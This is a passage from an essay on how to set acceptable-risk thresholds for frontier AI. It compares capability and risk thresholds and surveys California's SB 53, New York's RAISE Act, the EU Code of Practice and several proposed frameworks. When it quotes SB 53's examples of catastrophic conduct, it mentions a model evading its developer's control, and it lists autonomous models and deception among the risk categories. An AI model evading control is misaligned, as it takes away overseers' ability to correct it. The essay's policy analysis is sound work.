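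The Frontier Model Forum sees capability thresholds as a compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds. It concedes that capability thresholds can fail to account for how people will use a system, and it would like risk thresholds to play a larger role once reliable risk estimates exist.

The Frontier Model Forum's later report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), adds that aviation safety is mostly about preventing accidents, while much of the worry about frontier AI is about deliberate misuse. Biological knowledge that helps one person make a weapon may also help another develop a drug, so a rule that blocks the weapon can block the drug too.

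These are good reasons not to trust a calculated probability of catastrophe. But a company that uses capability thresholds still accepts some risk. For example, it might release every model that can't help an amateur make a known virus. If those models still help skilled attackers, the company has accepted that danger, whether or not anyone has estimated it. Leaving out the number avoids false precision but makes the decision harder for outsiders to challenge.

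In a related criticism, Ziosi and colleagues say that capability thresholds often leave out factors such as the number of would-be attackers, which makes it hard to say how strong the safeguards need to be. They also think these thresholds are poorly suited to harms that tests of a model's performance don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

### Risk compared with what?

Most developers look at marginal risk, but they don't all measure it from the same baseline. Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI, but also considers competitors' models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, meaning those people couldn't achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models.

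The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep". If a rule lets each new model raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by up to 10% of its current level, eight models could more than double that chance without any developer breaking the rule. If the 10% were instead measured from the level on a fixed date, the second such increase would exceed the limit. But with a fixed baseline, a developer could be blocked because of risks that other companies had created.

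Ziosi and colleagues point out that the comparison with the best existing system resembles the French railway rule that a new line must be at least as safe as an equivalent old one. However, a new metro line often replaces the old one, whereas a new AI model usually joins those already in use. Two models that are each "no worse" than what came before can be more dangerous together than either is alone, for example if having both makes it easier for attackers to find one with weak safeguards.

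### Fifty deaths, but how likely?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a model evading its developer's control. (OpenAI's version mentions deaths but leaves out serious injuries.)

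The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities. It doesn't forbid them to release a model above a particular level of risk. The term "material" excludes trivial risks, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic is trivial.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that legislators passed in 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Lawmakers later dropped the ban and rewrote the bill to follow California's act, including the threshold of 50 people and the words "foreseeable and material". Neither "unreasonable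 risk" nor "foreseeable and material" specifies a numerical level of risk. The European regulation on driverless vehicles also uses "unreasonable risk", but adds an example figure.

A rule that sets a severity but no probability specifies which harms it covers, but not how much of the risk a developer may take. Suppose a model has a 1-in-100 chance per year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 60 people. The death toll is above California's threshold of 50, so the developer has to address the risk in its framework if it is foreseeable and material. The death toll would still be above the threshold if the chance were 1 in 10 million, and the definition gives no probability at which the developer may release the model.

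Britain's Health and Safety Executive also uses a threshold of 50 deaths, but it adds a maximum frequency of once in 5,000 years. By that standard, the model with the 1-in-100 chance would fail and the one with the 1-in-10-million chance would pass.

A severity threshold can also exclude a larger risk while covering a smaller one. A model with a 1-in-10 yearly chance of an attack that kills 40 people and injures nobody would cause four expected deaths a year. A model with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 would cause 0.6. California's definition covers the second attack but not the first, unless the first also does more than $1 billion in damage.

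### The European code

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but sets no acceptable probability for general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define and justify their own criteria for accepting systemic risks, and to leave a safety margin.

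A signatory normally has to divide each risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, with at least one tier above the level its model has reached. The signatory may add risk estimates to the tiers, or use other criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words, for example by calling a catastrophe "unlikely".

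OpenAI's governance framework describes its cyber tiers as measurable and as incorporating risk estimates, but the published tiers describe abilities. At the highest tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The code would allow OpenAI to also publish a numerical limit, such as 1 in 100,000 per year, but nothing requires it to. A competitor could choose a limit a thousand times looser if it could justify that choice to European officials.

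The laws partly grew out of the companies' own policies, which GovAI describes as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. This made the rules easier for companies to follow, but it also meant lawmakers started from documents that specified no probability of harm.

### Proposals that go further

Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive their capability thresholds from risk thresholds. They cite aviation and nuclear limits to show that other regulators state acceptable probabilities, but they don't propose copying those levels.

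Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe how to turn a risk threshold into day-to-day rules in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer first states its risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity. It then chooses key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and key control indicators, such as the share of harmful requests its safeguards block. Whenever a risk indicator reaches a certain level, the matching control indicator must be high enough to keep the risk within the tolerance.

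As an invented example, suppose a developer will tolerate a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that its AI model contributes to a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. Using risk modeling, the developer estimates that without safeguards the chance is 1 in 100 once the AI model can solve half the problems in a hacking test. If the risk falls in proportion to the harmful requests that get through, the safeguards must block 90% of them. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, they would have to block 99%. An auditor could check the test score and the share of requests blocked without observing a billion-dollar attack.

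The estimate of 1 in 100 is the weak point, because it depends on the same uncertain risk modelling as any other estimate of catastrophe. But the method does make the company's assumptions clear. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Campos and colleagues adapted the method from established risk management practice in nuclear power and aviation. It would work just as well with a tolerance chosen in some other way.

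Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, rely even less on risk levels from other industries in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). To help companies meet the commitments they made in Seoul, they propose thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories. The categories include weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models, which most company frameworks cover, as well as deception, toxic content, discrimination and economic disruption.

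Many of these harms have no obvious equivalent in a reactor accident. A hiring system that rejects qualified women may kill nobody, so a limit on the yearly probability of death can't show when its behaviour becomes intolerable. Raman and colleagues recommend aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are limited. This is reasonable if companies tighten the thresholds as they learn more, but a rough threshold could become permanent because a company has built its business around it.

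### Who should choose the level?

Companies currently make most of these decisions themselves. They know their models best and can act before a legislature has agreed on anything. Without their voluntary frameworks, no thresholds would have existed while the first laws were being drafted. But companies earn money from releasing a model, while other people would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe.

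Koessler and colleagues prefer regulators for this reason. A regulator can also bind every company in its jurisdiction, so a careful developer doesn't have to worry about losing business to a less careful local competitor. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

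Regulators have weaknesses too. They often know less about a new model than the company that built it, and they may take years to correct a mistaken rule. A national regulator would also choose a level of risk for people in other countries.

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, says that acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit require "inclusive public discourse" and institutions that represent collective values, and that companies should not have the final say. Developers can contribute by being open about how they make decisions.

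The OECD surveyed experts and held a public consultation on AI thresholds before the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. According to the OECD's account of the summit discussion, participants agreed that any answer to "how safe is safe enough?" involves value judgements, and that stating the answer as a probability can hide those judgements. They wanted governments, companies, academics, civil society and the public to stay involved in setting thresholds. They also warned against groupthink, because developers tend to focus on the same few risks.

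The discussion didn't settle how to stop companies from gaming a threshold, what should happen when a company crosses one, or what probability would be acceptable. Consultations are useful for finding objections, but respondents choose to take part and may differ greatly from the people who would bear the risk. Ziosi and colleagues mention panels of different stakeholders as another way to get public input. Panel members have more time to understand the subject than people answering a survey, though someone still has to select them.

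Asking the public for a number may not work well, since many of the Australians in the SARA survey gave answers that implied very different levels of acceptable risk. A regulator would probably learn more by asking people to choose between specific options, such as a two-year delay that halves a risk and an immediate release that brings a new medicine sooner. The regulator could then propose a limit, publish the reasons for it and let people object before companies had to comply. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did something similar when it gave its safety goals a trial period.
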